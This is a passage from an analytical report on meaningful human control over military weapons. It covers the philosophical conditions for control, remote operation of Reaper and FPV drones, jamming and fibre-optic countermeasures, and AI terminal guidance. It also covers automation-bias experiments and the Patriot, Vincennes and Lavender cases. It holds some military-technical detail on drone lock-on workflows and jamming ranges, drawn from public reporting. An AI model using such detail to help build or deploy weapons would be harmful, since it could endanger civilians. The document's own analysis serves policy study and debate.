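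The connection can also weaken with time. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States paper for the CCW experts, explains the US Defense Department's policy on "unintended engagements". These include accidental attacks on civilians and attacks on authorized targets when the situation has changed significantly since the authorization, for example after a negotiated ceasefire. The policy requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. A commander's intention at launch is therefore not enough even on the American view, which is generally more favourable to autonomy than the ICRC's.

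### Control and judgement

The American paper nevertheless objects to making control the standard, and prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It describes an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but approves the strikes it recommends by "reflexively pressing a button". This operator has control but exercises little or no judgement. The paper also describes automation that reduces a pilot's control while serving the pilot's intentions. When a US Air Force jet is about to hit the ground, a safety system takes over, pulls the aircraft clear and hands back control. The United States concludes that control is a useful means but should not be an end in itself.

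This disagreement is partly about words. The American paper uses "control" to mean operating the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would deny that the reflexive operator has meaningful control, because a good reason not to fire would not change what the operator does. Their concept of control includes much of what the Americans call judgement.

But the distinction still matters, because a person can also have judgement without control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a weapon that chooses its own targets and gives a human very little time to veto the attack. A supervisor might correctly recognize a school bus on the screen but be too late to stop the attack. A person exercises judgement by weighing the reasons for and against an attack, and has control when the weapon's behaviour depends on the outcome of that judgement. A requirement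 that mentions only one of them could be met without the other.

Remote operators may also lack control over their own decisions. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018), in *Lethal Military Robots*, argue that distance, speed and the dehumanization of the enemy can disengage operators morally and emotionally, and that responsible decisions require a vivid awareness of what is at stake. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, argues that when artificial intelligence picks out the possible targets and sets the pace, the operator is one element of a larger system and no longer simply a user in charge of a tool. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this casts doubt on whether the mechanism behind the decision is still the operator's own. Experiments are needed to establish how often operators approve strikes by reflex, but the concept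 of control has to allow for the possibility that they do.

### Control with and without prediction

Control and predictability often go together, which makes it easy to treat them as one thing. Examples of all four combinations exist:

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Controlled** | A drone crew fires at a parked radar vehicle in open desert | A commander sends soldiers to take a hill |
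| **Uncontrolled** | A time bomb ticks down where nobody can reach it | A weapon that learns as it goes hunts through a town after losing its radio link |

The drone crew choose the target, can hold fire and have good reason to be confident about the result. The commander on the hill knows far less, because the soldiers will choose their own route and decide when to shoot, and the commander may not learn what they did until afterwards. Most people would still say the commander is in control of the soldiers.

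*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses delegation in general, but its explanation fits this case. A manager can delegate a complex task because subordinates have absorbed the organization's purposes through training and shared experience. The manager can also ask whether they see why something matters, and correct them if they don't. Soldiers learn their commander's reasons in the same way, even though their movements are unpredictable. They are also responsible agents who can refuse an unlawful order. According to Baum and colleagues, these ways of conveying purposes are not reliably available with AI systems, so people must spell out in advance what soldiers would understand without being told. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes understanding control over autonomous weapons through the relationship between commander and soldiers.

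This example is consistent with the view that control depends on prediction. The commander can be fairly sure that the soldiers will try to take the hill and will not shoot prisoners, and perhaps the commander's control extends only as far as that confidence. The example shows that a person can control others without being able to predict each thing they do, but it leaves open how detailed the prediction must be.

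In the time bomb example, it matters whose control is in question. A disposal team that can read the timer but not reach the bomb knows when it will explode and roughly what it will destroy. The team can clear the area but cannot influence the bomb. The person who set the timer can no longer stop it either, but that person foresaw the explosion and chose it, so responsibility traces back to that choice. A commander who launches a predictable weapon that cannot be recalled is like the person who set the timer, while an officer who takes over the command post an hour later is like the disposal team.

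In the last example, nobody can foresee or influence the weapon's behaviour. Royakkers and Olsthoorn find it hard to see how anyone could have sufficient control over armed robots that learn. But they think unclear responsibility is probably not a good reason to renounce these robots, since a person still decides whether to deploy them. As in the coin example, people who knowingly rely on a process they can't predict may have to answer for the outcome. Being answerable doesn't give them control over it, just as accepting a "blank check" doesn't give the general control.

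### The landmine and the piloted drone

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not discuss landmines, but their conditions give a fairly clear result for a mine in a field that farmers use. The soldier who buries it can know exactly how it works and accept the blame for what it does, so tracing is possible. Tracking fails because the mine responds to weight, much as the classifier responded to snow. The mine would stay armed even after the war ended and there was no longer any reason for it to be there.

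A harder case is the commander who wants to keep everyone out of the field, including farmers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a similar commander, who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They argue that this weapon satisfies both tracking and tracing because it responds to the reasons of the person who deployed it, even though those reasons are wrong. This seems to imply that the first commander controls the mine as long as the commander wants the field empty. That conclusion has some appeal, since the commander is plainly guilty and should not be able to plead a loss of control. But it is hard to reconcile with the tracking condition, which was supposed to concern relevant moral reasons.

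Commanders who lay a mine fail the ICRC's test whether they are careless or ruthless. They don't know who will step on it or when, so they have no intention closely connected to a specific attack. Under the American emphasis on carrying out the commander's intentions, the mine might be acceptable while the fighting lasts, but a death after a ceasefire would look like an unintended engagement.

A piloted drone with an attentive, well-informed crew passes every test. If a child walks into view, the crew hold fire and the drone does not shoot. If the crew approve strikes by reflex, the drone fails the tracking test, because the child's presence makes no difference to whether it fires. The ICRC's test, as worded, gives a less clear result, because the operator may well intend to hit the object on the screen, and the missile hits it. But the ICRC also says that control must preserve human agency,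 and approving strikes by reflex hardly does that.

Now suppose that software suggests the targets and the crew considers each one carefully but overestimates the software's accuracy. The engineers know its error rate but assume that the crew will catch the mistakes. When the software is right, the attack has the result the crew intended and may pass the ICRC's test. Tracing fails even then, because nobody both understands the software's limits and feels responsible for its use. Having a person decide on each attack therefore does not guarantee control as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it.

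### Whose reasons, and how much response

The case of the ruthless commander shows a gap in the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that their definition requires the system to track human reasons but does not specify whose, so the reasons of designers, legislators and policy-makers all qualify. A weapon that did not carry out its operator's order to bomb a hospital could therefore count as under human control, because it would be responding to the reasons behind the law.

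Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, try to make the condition usable by arranging reasons on a scale according to how close they are to the action. A driver's intention to steer right is close, and the plan to get home safely is more distant. A car could carry out every immediate intention and still not get the driver home safely. In war, the operator may want to hit a truck now, the commander may want to keep a road open, and the government may want to avoid turning the population against it. The scale does not settle which of these reasons should prevail when they conflict.

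Veluwenkamp (2022) finds a further ambiguity in the word "reasons". A motivating reason is the belief and desire that move someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. An operator who believes a truck is carrying rockets has a motivating reason to fire at it, but if it is actually carrying refugees, there is a normative reason not to. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. Drug addicts act on their cravings but lack control because they can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. If tracking does concern normative reasons, the ruthless commander's mine fails the tracking condition after all.

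This reading creates a problem of its own. On many moral theories, normative reasons are the same for everyone. If sparing civilians is equally a reason for the operator, the designer and the minister, then the fact that a weapon tracks this reason doesn't identify who is responsible for what it does. Veluwenkamp sees three ways out:

- Deny that reasons are the same for everyone, which means rejecting some widely held moral theories.
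- Return to motivating reasons, and give up the support of the theory of guidance control.
- Let tracing alone determine who is responsible.

Veluwenkamp prefers to rely on tracing, which seems right, since the tracing condition is meant to find a person. Baum and colleagues defend a version of the first answer. They argue that people have some reasons because of their roles, so a system can track the reasons someone has as a supervisor, for example. They accept that this restricts the theory to cases where such a person exists. Armies define roles more clearly than most organizations, but the engineers who train a weapon's software may work for a company outside the chain of command.

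The other main objection is that neither condition has a clear threshold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a "reasonable threshold" for how reliably the system must respond to the world, and expect it to vary with the context, but they give no method for setting it. If a weapon recognized 95 out of 100 surrendering soldiers, the theory would not settle whether it met the tracking condition. Guidance control has a similar weakness. A mechanism can respond to reasons in general and still miss the one that mattered, and critics doubt that people are responsible for ignoring a reason they could not have recognized. The tracing condition is no more exact. It requires someone to understand the system's capabilities, or at least be able to, but a commander might know a weapon's test results thoroughly and have no idea how its software classifies an object.

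Researchers have begun to look for ways to measure human control, mostly in cars. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for instance, compares the behaviour of drivers in partially automated cars with how much control they feel they have. Such measurements could show that one design gives people more control than another, but not how much control a person must have before they may use a lethal weapon. That threshold might come from the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, and it would presumably be higher beside a town than in the open sea.

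## Remote control: how it works and the case for and against it

The crew of a remotely operated weapon may sit on another continent or in a shelter a few kilometres from the front. The American MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed aircraft, has a crew of two, a pilot who flies it and a sensor operator who works its cameras. Soldiers in Ukraine use huge numbers of much smaller first-person-view (FPV) drones. A single pilot watches the video from the drone's nose camera and flies the drone, with its explosive, into the target.

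In *Robo-Wars*, Leveringhaus and Giacca divide a strike into observing, analysing, deciding, acting and assessing the result. Under remote control, a person carries out most or all of these steps, but what that person knows and can still change varies from step to step.

### From the sensor to the impact

The crew see only what the sensors pick up, though they can turn the camera, fly closer or keep watching. A Reaper's video goes up to a satellite, down to a ground station and through ground networks to the crew, whose commands take the same route in reverse. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* puts the delay at 0.25 to 1 second each way, citing a 2005 report. *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, by the British air force officer Edwards, gives a delay of 1 to 5 seconds. A new satellite link cut the Reaper's transmission time by a factor of ten,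 according to an American test manager in Unmanned Systems Technology's *MQ-9 Reaper Drone Tests with Upgraded SATCOM Capabilities* (2023). Small drones have delays of two to three seconds, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), published by the American research institute CSIS.

The crew therefore see the scene as it was a moment ago, and their commands take effect a moment later. If the two delays add up to two seconds, a person on foot moves about 3 metres in that time and a truck at 60 km/h about 33 metres. The delay matters a great deal if the truck is overtaking a bus and hardly at all if it is parked.

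Next, the crew must work out what they are looking at, using the picture and any other intelligence. The picture may be poor, since many FPV drones still use analogue video, which is cheap and reliable. The time available probably matters more than the delay. A Reaper crew can watch a building for hours and see who comes and goes, while an FPV drone's battery lasts minutes.

Then someone must check that the attack is lawful. For a planned strike, a commander can consult a lawyer, estimate the harm to civilians and change the weapon, the direction of approach or the hour. An FPV pilot who finds a target mid-flight has no time for this and must apply the rules and any orders about permitted targets without help. Either the pilot or a commander may have the authority to approve the strike. The commander may be watching the same video or may have heard only a radio description, in which case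 the decision depends on how well the crew described what they saw.

After release, the crew's options depend on the weapon. A missile that averages 300 metres a second takes about 27 seconds to travel eight kilometres. If it homes on a laser spot that the crew hold on the target, they can shift the spot to empty ground if they see a child appear early enough. They cannot redirect or stop an unpowered bomb that steers itself to fixed coordinates. An FPV pilot can turn the drone away almost until impact. The law requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Afterwards, a Reaper crew can inspect the damage through the same camera, whereas an FPV unit needs a second drone.

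### What a decision at each attack provides

The main advantage of remote control is that the operator can apply the rules of attack to a target they can see. The operator may also notice things that nobody thought to put in a target profile, such as soldiers climbing out of a vehicle with their hands up.

A remote operator can also reverse the decision when the facts change, and usually has information that is only seconds old. If a weapon searches for hours before it strikes, the commander's information may be hours old by then.

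Being out of danger should help the operator to use these opportunities. Olsthoorn and Royakkers, in *Risks and Robots*, observe that an uncrewed system has no instinct of self-preservation and can hold its fire in ambiguous situations, for example at a checkpoint. It can also fly low and slow, which should make mistakes less likely. However, Olsthoorn and Royakkers also cite 60 drone attacks in Pakistan in the three years after January 2006, which killed 14 Taliban leaders, while local authorities claimed that drone strikes near the Afghan border had killed at least 687 civilians. An autonomous weapon would not necessarily have done better with the same intelligence and orders, but the figures suggest that an operator's presence is not a safeguard in itself. Much depends on the information and orders that operators receive, and on their judgment under pressure.

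A third argument is that investigators can find out who decided, because video and radio records can show what the crew saw, when they saw it and who approved the strike. Responsibility can still be unclear. As Olsthoorn and Royakkers point out, one person may select the target and another press the button, under rules that a third person wrote. They call this an old problem that uncrewed systems have made relevant again. Armies can reduce it by assigning each decision to a named person, and Leveringhaus and Giacca recommend that states and armed forces clearly assign responsibility for deploying and supervising each weapon. With remote control, people at least make a decision about the particular target, and responsibility for that decision can be assigned.

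### Delay and fast defence

A control delay that does not matter when attacking a parked truck can cause a remote pilot to lose a fight with another aircraft. Thirtyacre put 29 experienced fighter pilots in a simulator, where each fought 12 short duels against a computer-controlled opponent. He varied the delay between the pilots' controls and the aircraft without telling them its length. Scores ran from −1, for a pilot directly in front of the enemy, to 1, for one directly behind and pointing at it. In duels that began at high speed, a delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by about 0.4, enough to turn an even match into a probable defeat. Pilots rolled too far or not far enough, and at delays of 0.75 seconds or more they also struggled to control their speed. They could still win despite the delay, but their simulated aircraft was much more agile than its opponent.

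Missile defence is a more important case than air combat by satellite link, which few people propose. A missile at twice the speed of sound covers nearly 700 metres in a second, and Edwards argues that an uncrewed aircraft under attack from one would have to react within milliseconds. A better link would not help the ship's automatic gun, because its crew are already aboard. Edwards says that even over a short distance, a person may lose precious seconds taking in the information and acting on it. This delay supports the military objection to requiring an operator to approve each shot. The objection doesn't extend to attacks on buildings, vehicles or people, because the attacker can usually wait.

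### Jamming and the return of the cable

A jammer drowns out a weapon's radio signal by broadcasting strong noise on the same frequencies. According to CSIS, Russian units surround valuable equipment with portable jammers that disrupt drones within 200 to 300 metres, as they make their final approach. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers sometimes interfere with Ukraine's own drones, and hills and buildings also block radio signals. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri, describes how jammers shrank during 2023 from systems on multi-ton trucks to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms.

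Remote control needs a signal in each direction, one for commands and one for video. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* suggests that interference with commands has not crippled Ukraine's small drones, but that video remains an acute weakness for both sides. Losing video is also worse for human control than losing commands, because a pilot without a picture might still be able to steer but would have no basis for deciding what to do about the target.

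Jamming can also affect weapons without an operator. The Excalibur artillery shell steers by satellite navigation, and Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian electronic warfare cut its accuracy from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

Both armies have found a simple answer to jamming, the fibre-optic drone. It unwinds a thin cable behind it that carries the commands and the video, so there is no radio link to jam. The picture stays clear even when the drone flies along a trench or into a building. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* says Russia turned to cables and jam-resistant radios because Ukrainian jamming was successful. Ukraine had experimented with fibre-optic drones since 2022, but Russia was the first to mass-produce them, from late 2024. In the view of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, these drones helped make Ukraine's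 position in the Russian region of Kursk unsustainable before its withdrawal in March 2025.

Ukraine has been catching up. Its commander-in-chief said in January 2026 that it still lagged behind in this technology, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reported that troops complained of shortages and defective drones. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reported that by September fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Russia is still extending the method to other aircraft. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reported in November that Russian forces had stepped up their use of a cable-controlled version of the Molniya drone.

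The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to fly, and it limits the range. Kostiuk and colleagues give 10 to 25 kilometres for Russian models, with some reports of 50 or even 65. Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that other drones can sever the cable by crossing it, so most systems add a radio backup. Чаппл, in *«Розумний колючий дріт»* ("Smart barbed wire"), describes a fence-like device that Ukraine now uses to snag and cut the cables. Edwards notes that robots in the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant also had their cables catch on rubble.

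Still, this experience weakens the claim that jamming forces armies to hand decisions to machines. Both sides faced some of the heaviest jamming in any war, yet they restored the operator's link on a large scale. They could do so because the operators were close to the front. A cable can't connect a Reaper to a crew on another continent, and satellite links have their own weaknesses, including the loss of the satellite.

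### Staffing and the operators' own safety

Each remote decision needs a person who is free to make it. A Reaper needs more people than the two who fly its mission. DefenseMirror's *MQ-9s Demo SATCOM Launch & Recovery in U.S.A.F. Exercise* describes the separate ground crews and equipment that American forces keep at forward airfields for take-off and landing. A satellite link can now replace them.

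The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukrainian production at 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, or more than 12,000 a day. One pilot can fly several drones in a day, one after another, so the staffing problem is smaller than that figure suggests. The number of pilots limits how many drones can attack at the same time. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. According to CSIS, people operated all of these machines remotely. An attack with thousands of them at once would need thousands of operators, and Ukraine has fewer soldiers to spare than Russia.

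Software can let one person direct several drones by coordinating their routes and timing. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukrainian units using such software typically fly three to eight drones together, and soldiers at the front remain cautious about larger groups. But an operator with eight drones has, on average, an eighth as much time to consider each target as an operator with one. The software therefore reduces staffing partly by reducing human judgement, which is the main reason for having an operator.

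Operators near the front are also at risk. An enemy can locate a transmitter by its signal, and by early 2023 Russian forces were systematically attacking Ukraine's Starlink satellite terminals. The terminals' white casings and heat also made them easier to find, so Ukrainian soldiers began to bury, insulate and camouflage them. RUSI, a British defence research institute, reports that Russia's Rubicon units target drone operators. According to Forces News, a RUSI analyst links a rise in operators' deaths to Russian attacks on their hiding places. It is unclear how often radio signals revealed the operators' positions, since surveillance drones also cover the whole front. A fibre-optic drone emits no control signal, but the distance between its pilot and the target is still limited by the length of its cable.

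### When the pilot's decision ends

The other response to jamming is to rely on the link for less of the flight. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, Valle (2026) reported in June that soldiers in Ukraine still fly drones by hand, while neural networks recognize objects and steer the last stretch. Valle adds that full autonomy may be technically possible, but that armies would hardly want it.

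The VGI-9, a targeting system that CSIS describes as one of the most widely used, works like this:

1. The pilot enters a code and flies the drone towards the area, watching the video and a reading of signal strength.
2. If jamming begins on the way, the pilot can switch on a "cruise control" that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through the jammed zone.
3. The pilot searches for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on.
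4. The software flies the final approach. While the link lasts, the pilot can make small corrections, for instance towards the thinnest armour on a tank.

A rival module from the company The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100. When the operator flips a switch, the module puts a red square around the target and takes control. One algorithm then tracks the target while another flies the drone.

CSIS estimates that strikes succeed 10 to 20% of the time without such software and 70 to 80% of the time with it, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. The estimates come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from controlled trials. A strike counts as successful if it hits within a reasonable radius, even if it disables a tank without destroying it. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with artificial intelligence, out of nearly 2 million that it built that year.

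Suppose a pilot locks a drone on to a military truck, jamming cuts the link and the drone destroys the truck. The human decision ended before the impact, because once the link failed the pilot could neither see the truck nor affect the drone. Exactly when it ended depends on what the pilot's controls can do. The pilot chose the target at lock-on, and if the pilot could then change only which part of the truck to hit, or nothing at all, the decision to attack ended there. If the pilot could still call off the attack, letting it continue was also a decision, and it remained open until the link failed. The description of the VGI-9 mentions only small corrections after lock-on, although CSIS says more generally that Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions.

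How much is lost depends on how much time remains. A drone flying at 72 km/h covers 300 metres in 15 seconds, during which a truck at 50 km/h drives about 200 metres. But CSIS also describes a Ukrainian system that can lock on from a kilometre away and operate by itself for up to three kilometres. The same drone would take two and a half minutes to fly that far, and the truck could drive two kilometres in that time, perhaps from an open road into a village. A pilot who expects jamming should therefore judge the target at lock-on as if the decision cannot be reversed, and not attack a truck that is heading for houses.

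Armies have long accepted something similar. With a "fire-and-forget" anti-tank missile, the gunner frames a tank in the sight and the missile's seeker locks on to the tank's image. After launch, the missile follows the tank without help, and the gunner cannot call it back. By the ICRC's criterion, the missile, like the jammed drone, is not autonomous as long as it keeps following the target a person chose.

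But the missile usually arrives within seconds, and the gunner knows from the start that the shot is final, whereas the drone pilot may be relying on a chance to abort that disappears without warning. The comparison may also become outdated, because the developer of the three-kilometre system is working on drones that receive a mission before take-off and then find and attack targets within a set zone without any communication. The soldier would then choose a zone instead of a truck, which would make the weapon autonomous by the ICRC's definition.

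### Killing from a distance

Some critics object to remote killing even when the link works and the operator is careful, partly because they worry that distance makes killing too easy. Olsthoorn and Royakkers draw on the psychologist Albert Bandura, who found that people behave worse towards those they see as less than human. They quote an operator in Qatar who compared the work to a video game. They also discuss a proposal to spare operators stress by replacing the real picture with an abstract one, but they fear this would make the enemy seem even less human.

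Yet the stress on crews is evidence against the objection about emotional distance. Studies of Predator crews reported physical and emotional fatigue and tension at home. Crews may see civilians die because of what they did and have dinner with their children soon after their shift. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* acknowledges that long surveillance through live video can create a kind of intimacy with the target. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates may never see the people they kill, so if emotional distance is the problem, artillery and high-altitude bombing are usually worse than a drone with a good camera.

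Another objection is that remote control makes combat unfair. The legal scholar Paul Kahn argues that soldiers may kill each other only because each puts the other at risk, so a side that faces no danger loses this justification. The philosopher Bradley Strawser replies that armed forces have a duty to protect their own members. Kahn's argument would also rule out older ways of fighting, since armies have always tried to strike from where the enemy cannot strike back. It also does not apply to the war in Ukraine, where both sides have drones and hunt each other's drone pilots.

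A more specific complaint is based on Michael Walzer's view of just war, which holds that soldiers must try to spare civilians even at some risk to themselves. Remote operators take no such risk. Defenders answer that sending a drone for a closer look can itself be the extra care Walzer asks for. Olsthoorn and Royakkers expect most people to find this answer insufficient. But the point of accepting risk is to make civilians safer, and if an operator can do that without danger, it is hard to see what the danger would add. The complaint is justified where an army protects its soldiers by exposing civilians to more harm, and it then applies equally to a bomber that stays high to avoid anti-aircraft fire.

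Comparing remote weapons with older ones does less to ease the worry that keeping soldiers safe makes wars easier to start. Olsthoorn and Royakkers believe the American campaign in northern Pakistan would have been much smaller without drones, if it had happened at all, partly because Pakistan would not have allowed crewed aircraft into its airspace. The worry is a serious reason for parliaments to watch how governments use remote weapons, but not a reason to prefer autonomous ones, which need even fewer soldiers.

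## How much an operator's approval decides

Under remote control, a person decides on each attack. Increasingly, software finds the target first and the person only approves or rejects it. The person may look carefully at the evidence before approving, or may approve largely out of habit. Researchers know about this from a few experiments and a handful of wartime cases.

### What a supervisor needs

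The ICRC gives three conditions for a human on the loop: continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so. These apply in much the same way to an operator who must approve each attack. The operator has to be aware of both the target's surroundings and what the machine is doing. An operator who hasn't noticed a bus pulling up beside the target, for example, won't know to press the abort button.

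Intervening can also be dangerous. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot without knowing what state the aircraft is in may crash it. The ICRC cites the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 as an example. Weapons are usually easier to interrupt than aircraft because holding fire is often safe, though not for a ship with a missile heading toward it.

Supervisors also have to judge when they will need to step in. To do that, they must know how the system will behave and what its surroundings will be like, so supervision depends partly on predictability. Most existing autonomous weapons are supervised, and armed forces mostly use them at sea or around bases, where fewer civilians are at risk than in towns.

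### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Even with all three conditions in place, a supervisor may not use them well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads people to act on bad advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (errors of omission). Lyell and Coiera's review of the research found that people made significantly more of these errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Supervisors may therefore check better software less and be more likely to miss the errors it still makes.

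Some people have the opposite problem, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. They reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable.

The moral buffer, the shifting of responsibility onto the machine, concerns who operators feel is making the decision. It is easy to confuse with automation bias, which concerns what they believe about the target. An officer could doubt a recommendation and still approve it, expecting the computer to get the blame. More accurate information about the software's error rate might correct the officer's beliefs without changing that attitude.

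### Experiments on following advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a simple military task. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in training, and whether the advice was correct.

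Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Their readiness to follow the algorithm depended on how familiar they were with AI. The estimated probability of changing an answer was 19% for the least familiar, peaked at 29% for the moderately familiar, and was 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the overconfidence of people who know a little about AI. After advice from an algorithm, people who had got every practice round right changed their answer 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who had got none right. Hearing that the algorithm had been tested extensively raised the probability of changing an answer by less than two percentage points.

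These figures measure how much the advice influenced people, not how many mistakes they made, since it is sensible to change a wrong answer after good advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring mistakes. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university, using the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the algorithm's advice.

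The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. Both figures are lowered by counting the rounds, roughly half, in which the algorithm's advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated probability of following it was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0 to 21.3%), after adjustment for age, sex, skill and background in AI.

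The cadets were no better than civilians at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust, because they seem to include people who kept their answer because it already agreed with the advice. The number of rounds in the analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with an algorithm, which suggests that such cases were not excluded.

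These percentages do not carry over directly to real targeting. The cadets were volunteers taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. More importantly, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Someone who reviews recommended targets usually sees the machine's answer first and has no earlier judgement to defend, so the experiments may well understate automation bias in targeting. They also did not test errors of omission.

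### How many errors a review removes

Suppose software recommends 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. If reviewers reject 30% of the wrong ones, they stop three and approve seven. Most of the software's errors pass review even though a person has approved every strike.

The value of the review also depends on how often reviewers reject targets that are right:

| What reviewers reject | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Wrong share of approvals |
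|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 30% of the wrong targets | 90 | 7 | 7.2% |
| 30% of all targets | 63 | 7 | 10% |
| 90% of the wrong and 10% of the right | 81 | 1 | 1.2% |

If 10 of 100 recommended targets are wrong, reviewers who reject 30% at random will prevent about three wrong strikes and 27 correct ones. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are careful. To know what its reviewers contribute, an army would have to measure how often they reject wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones.

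The number of reviewers limits how careful they can be. If 20 drones search an area and each raises one candidate target every five minutes, reviewers receive four candidates a minute. If reviews average one minute, four people must review full time. In practice four would be too few, because candidates would arrive unevenly and reviewers with no spare time could not clear the queue after a busy spell. With a fifth reviewer, the average wait would be around half a minute, assuming that candidates arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others. Staffing five posts around the clock in eight-hour shifts requires 15 people.

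A vehicle driving at 60 km/h would cover a kilometre during a one-minute review, so someone or something has to track it. If the army assigned only one reviewer to the 20 drones, that person would have 15 seconds for each candidate.

### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and killed three airmen. The Patriot's computer tracks and classifies approaching objects while a crew supervises. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a complicated cascade of human and machine failures. The automated tracking and the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles both failed, and established practice favoured the automatic settings.

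The ICRC warns, citing the Patriot's history, that air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the systems. A crew in that position can intervene but has little time and is working from false information. If the screen shows a missile coming towards them, they also have a strong reason not to wait. Blaming automation bias alone would be too simple, because even an alert and sceptical crew might have had no other information.

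Air defence operators have also made the opposite error. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. A rule giving a person the final decision would not have saved the airliner.

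### Lavender

The best-known reports of hurried review concern Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify their accounts, the officers said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics of a militant each person matched. People with high scores became potential targets, reportedly as many as 37,000 at one point.

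One officer described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male, according to the summary in Longreads (2024). Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had chosen someone. The army authorized sweeping use of the system after a manual check of several hundred targets found an error rate of about 10%, according to the part of Abraham's article that iSideWith reposted.

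Checking that a target is male would stop a strike on a woman whom the software had confused with a militant, but not a strike on a male civilian. The reported check measured Lavender's accuracy, not the officers'. Nobody has reported how many of the wrong names the officers caught, so there is no real figure corresponding to the 7% in the earlier calculation.

A shortage of officers would not fully explain such short reviews. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At ten minutes each, 26 people could do it in about a month. A large army could probably manage that, although thoroughly investigating each person would take far more staff time. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests the cause is a mix of automation bias, tired analysts and pressure to produce many targets. Renic and Schwarz, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient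 or Reckless?* (2024), go further, arguing that "target expansion, not refinement" is the purpose of such systems.

The IDF disputes most of this. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target.

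The two accounts disagree about what Lavender is, but less about the review. The army described what its directives require, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did, so both could be accurate. The 20-second figure may be wrong, since Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

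If so, retraining the reviewers would not solve the problem. An officer who approves a weakly supported target because the rules allow it is following policy. Abraham's sources similarly described being asked to treat the software's output as an order.

### The strikes on Iran

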